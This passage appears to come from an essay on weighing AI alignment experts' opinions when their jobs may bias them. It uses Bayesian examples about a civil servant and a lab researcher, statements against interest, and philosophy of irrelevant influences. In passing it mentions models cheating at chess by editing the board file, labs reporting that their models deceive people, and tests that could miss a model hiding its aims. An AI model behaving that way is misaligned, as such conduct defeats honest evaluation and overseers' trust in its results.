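Suppose Omar, a civil servant, can't follow the technical arguments and thinks alignment is equally likely to be tractable or hard. Suppose also that a researcher with no stake in the answer would call it tractable 80% of the time if it is tractable and 30% of the time if it is hard. If she tells him it is tractable, his odds that it is rise by a factor of 80/30, or about 2.7, which brings his probability to 73%.

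Now suppose she has a job that makes people more hopeful whatever the truth is, so the rates are 95% and 80%. Omar's odds then rise by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2, and he ends up at 54%. She may be as sincere and clever as before, but he learns little from her opinion because she would probably have held it either way.

The same reasoning applies to a campaigner for a slowdown whose job pushes him equally hard towards pessimism.

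| Who is speaking | Omar's probability that alignment is tractable, if they say "tractable" | Omar's probability that alignment is hard, if they say "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with no stake | 73% | 78% |
| A researcher whose job favors optimism | 54% | 80% |
| A campaigner whose job favors pessimism | 80% | 54% |

It makes no difference to Omar whether the job changed the researcher's mind, the lab hired only optimists, or the pessimists there keep quiet. In each case, he would probably hear "tractable" from the lab even if alignment were hard. The cause would matter only if he surveyed the whole field, because a survey would correct for the lab's hiring but not for changed beliefs.

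These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Omar may not know whether the job has affected this researcher. If he thinks it equally likely that it has or hasn't, he should average the two pairs of rates, which gives 87.5% and 55%. Her opinion then brings his probability to 61%.

### Statements against interest

Omar updates slightly more when the lab researcher says alignment is hard than when a researcher with no stake says so. If alignment were tractable, only 5% of people in her job would say it was hard, so he has few other ways to explain her opinion. Garriga-Alonso's optimism is similar evidence, since he gave up a safety job because of it.

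A statement against interest doesn't prove anything, though. Klement describes a politician whose support for gun control costs her campaign contributions. We might admire her courage, but it would be a mistake to infer that she is right about gun control.

A speaker's interest can also be unclear. If AI companies gain from exaggerating the dangers, as some critics say, an employee's warning may suit her employer. A warning about the power of AI is more likely to help a company than a statement that the company has no plan for controlling it. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no such plan, so his statement seems to count as one against interest, although his job there includes looking for flaws in alignment methods.

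People may also speak against their employer because of a grievance. Suppose one in 20 of the lab's researchers has fallen out with management and would call alignment hard whether or not it is. The lab's researchers would then say "hard" 24% of the time if alignment is hard and almost 10% of the time if it isn't. Hearing one of them say so would leave Omar 71% confident that alignment is hard, instead of 80%.

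Journalists can weaken the evidence further by looking for dissenters. Even if alignment is tractable, a lab with 100 researchers who each have a 5% chance of saying "hard" is more than 99% likely to have at least one who says it. A reporter who asks all of them and quotes the one who disagrees tells readers almost nothing. Omar would do much better to ask how many disagreed.

### Ten colleagues

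Suppose ten researchers at the lab tell Omar that alignment is tractable. If each formed their opinion independently, each would multiply his odds by about 1.2, taking him to 85%. Two researchers with no stake would take him to 88%. But if all ten are repeating one person's opinion, as Hanna's colleagues at lunch might have been, he should stay at 54%.

In principle, he could learn much more from polling the lab, because about 95 of 100 researchers would say "tractable" if the problem is tractable, and only about 80 would if it isn't. But he would have to know those percentages in advance, and the researchers would have to make their mistakes independently, which colleagues probably don't.

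### When the researcher doubts her own belief

Hanna may also wonder whether to trust herself. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might believe in the distinction because he chose Oxford.

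In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when such a discovery should make someone less confident. In her main example, people watch a video and then read data that convince them that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video made half of the viewers misread the data, but they won't say which half. A participant can't reasonably argue that pets do help, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore be in the unaffected half, because this argument assumes that the belief in question is true.

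Vavova's principle is that a person should become less sure of a belief if she has good reason to think she is mistaken, and that reason doesn't depend on the belief or the arguments for it. Suppose Hanna had offers from a lab and from a group that works on agent foundations, and she chose the lab because it was closer to home. She thinks both places are equally good at teaching people to judge how hard alignment is, but people who join the lab end up hopeful and people who join the other group end up gloomy. Something other than the evidence seems to be affecting people at one or both places, and she has no independent reason to think it is only the other place, so she should be less confident.

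But she might have such a reason. If she can see failures and successes that outsiders can't, she may be better placed to judge than the theorists, and she can say so without assuming that alignment is tractable. She might also learn that the theorists all work for one very charismatic person, while her colleagues come from many different backgrounds. Vavova uses a similar example, in which Cohen could worry less if he knew that Harvard's professors influenced their students more than Oxford's did.

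Hanna and the theorists may have reason to worry even if reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Vavova argues that people can still break their own standards. If Hanna believes in checking welcome and unwelcome results equally carefully, but learns that people in her position usually don't, she has a reason to doubt her conclusion.

Some doubts are too weak to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they still give a person a reason to investigate further. Hanna could reread the strongest paper against her agenda, or ask a theorist what she has missed, without lowering her estimate first.

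### Would discounting leave any experts?

Nearly everyone who knows much about alignment has a stake in the answer. Lab employees have salaries and shares, independent researchers have grants, and campaigners have a cause. If Omar discounts them all, he may have nobody left to learn from.

White had a more general worry. If we could keep a belief only with independent proof that we are reliable, we would have to give up almost everything we believe, because we eventually have to rely on our own reasoning. Vavova agrees that this demand is too strict, and her principle requires people to revise a belief only when they have positive evidence of a mistake. So Omar couldn't discount an expert's opinion just because the expert has an employer. He would need evidence that this kind of job affects people's judgments, which the experiments with law students and debaters partly supply. Those experiments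 suggest a moderate discount, much smaller than the one in his example. If the job only raised the rates to 85% and 45%, the lab researcher's opinion would still increase his confidence to 65%.

Experts whose views have been discounted are also still useful if their interests differ. When a lab researcher says alignment is tractable and the campaigner says it is hard, Omar is back at 50%, because he expected both answers. But if they agree that today's tests would miss a model that hides its aims, he can be fairly sure of that, because the lab researcher has admitted something inconvenient.

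### Who gets the discount?

People tend to suspect their opponents of bias. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how often people can rationally keep a belief in the face of disagreement by attributing bias to those who disagree. Discounting only one side could lead Omar to opposite conclusions from the same two statements, "tractable" from the lab researcher and "hard" from the campaigner. He ends up 75% sure that alignment is hard if he discounts only the lab researcher, but 69% sure that it is tractable if he discounts only the campaigner.

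Yudkowsky advised readers to be especially suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they dislike, and not to expect much insight into a technical question from psychoanalyzing the people involved. This is good advice for both his allies and his critics. Vavova's requirement of independence also applies to such attacks. A pessimist who argues that lab researchers must be biased because alignment is obviously hard is using the disputed belief to decide whom to trust. An optimist who explains away MIRI's pessimism because the models are obviously fine makes the same mistake.

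### Honest researchers with a view

Another objection is that people can have strong expectations and still do honest research. A researcher who tests whether models misbehave defended their group against a charge of this kind by comparing it to a team that already suspects cigarettes cause cancer. An outsider could probably guess the results of that team's studies, but good researchers would still report the ones that found nothing, because they want people to understand the harm accurately. The researcher's own group publishes its code and transcripts. They expected some models to cheat at chess by editing the file that recorded the board, but couldn't predict which ones.

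This is a fair reply. We learn little from a group's opinion if it would hold that opinion whatever it found, but we may learn a lot from its experiments if it would have published the opposite result. To judge this, Omar could look for unwelcome findings in the group's past papers. A lab that has repeatedly published evidence that its own models deceive people has earned some trust when it reports a good result. A pessimistic group earns it by reporting tests that models passed, as its critics expected. If a group has never published an unwelcome result, Omar can't tell whether it had none or left them out, so he should keep the discount.

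### Arguments and dated predictions

The best way to avoid the problem is to judge the arguments, and even an outsider can often judge part of them. Omar may not be able to tell whether interpretability will work on a superintelligence, but he can ask whether the tests used real models or small ones, who designed them, and whether anyone outside the company got the same result. If he can assess an argument properly, he should give little extra weight to Hanna's belief in it, since he has already counted her reasons.

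Some people think this is enough, because selection affects which opinions spread on every subject, and a reader can make up for it by searching a little more, since both sides have published their arguments. This works best where someone can check the answer. Astronomers could calculate how Mercury's orbit should shift under Newton's theory and see that the observed shift was different, whatever they wanted to be true. Nobody can make the equivalent check for a superintelligence yet, so after an hour of reading Omar may have two persuasive cases and no way to choose between them.

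Dated predictions are the nearest substitute. Suppose Hanna gives a 90% chance to each of ten encouraging test results, and six of them happen. That outcome is more than 20 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 90%, so she is very probably too hopeful about her own tools. Omar can see this without knowing her salary or her motives. He could also score a campaigner who gave each new model a 90% chance of failing a particular test.

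Predicting next year's test results well wouldn't make Hanna a good judge of systems more capable than people. But if she is consistently too hopeful about results that arrive within a year, Omar has good reason to think she is also too hopeful about results ten years away. Shah's estimate from 2019 and Hubinger's from early 2024 are useful partly because we know when they were made. Most researchers have published nothing as specific, so Omar would have to ask them for predictions now and wait for the results.
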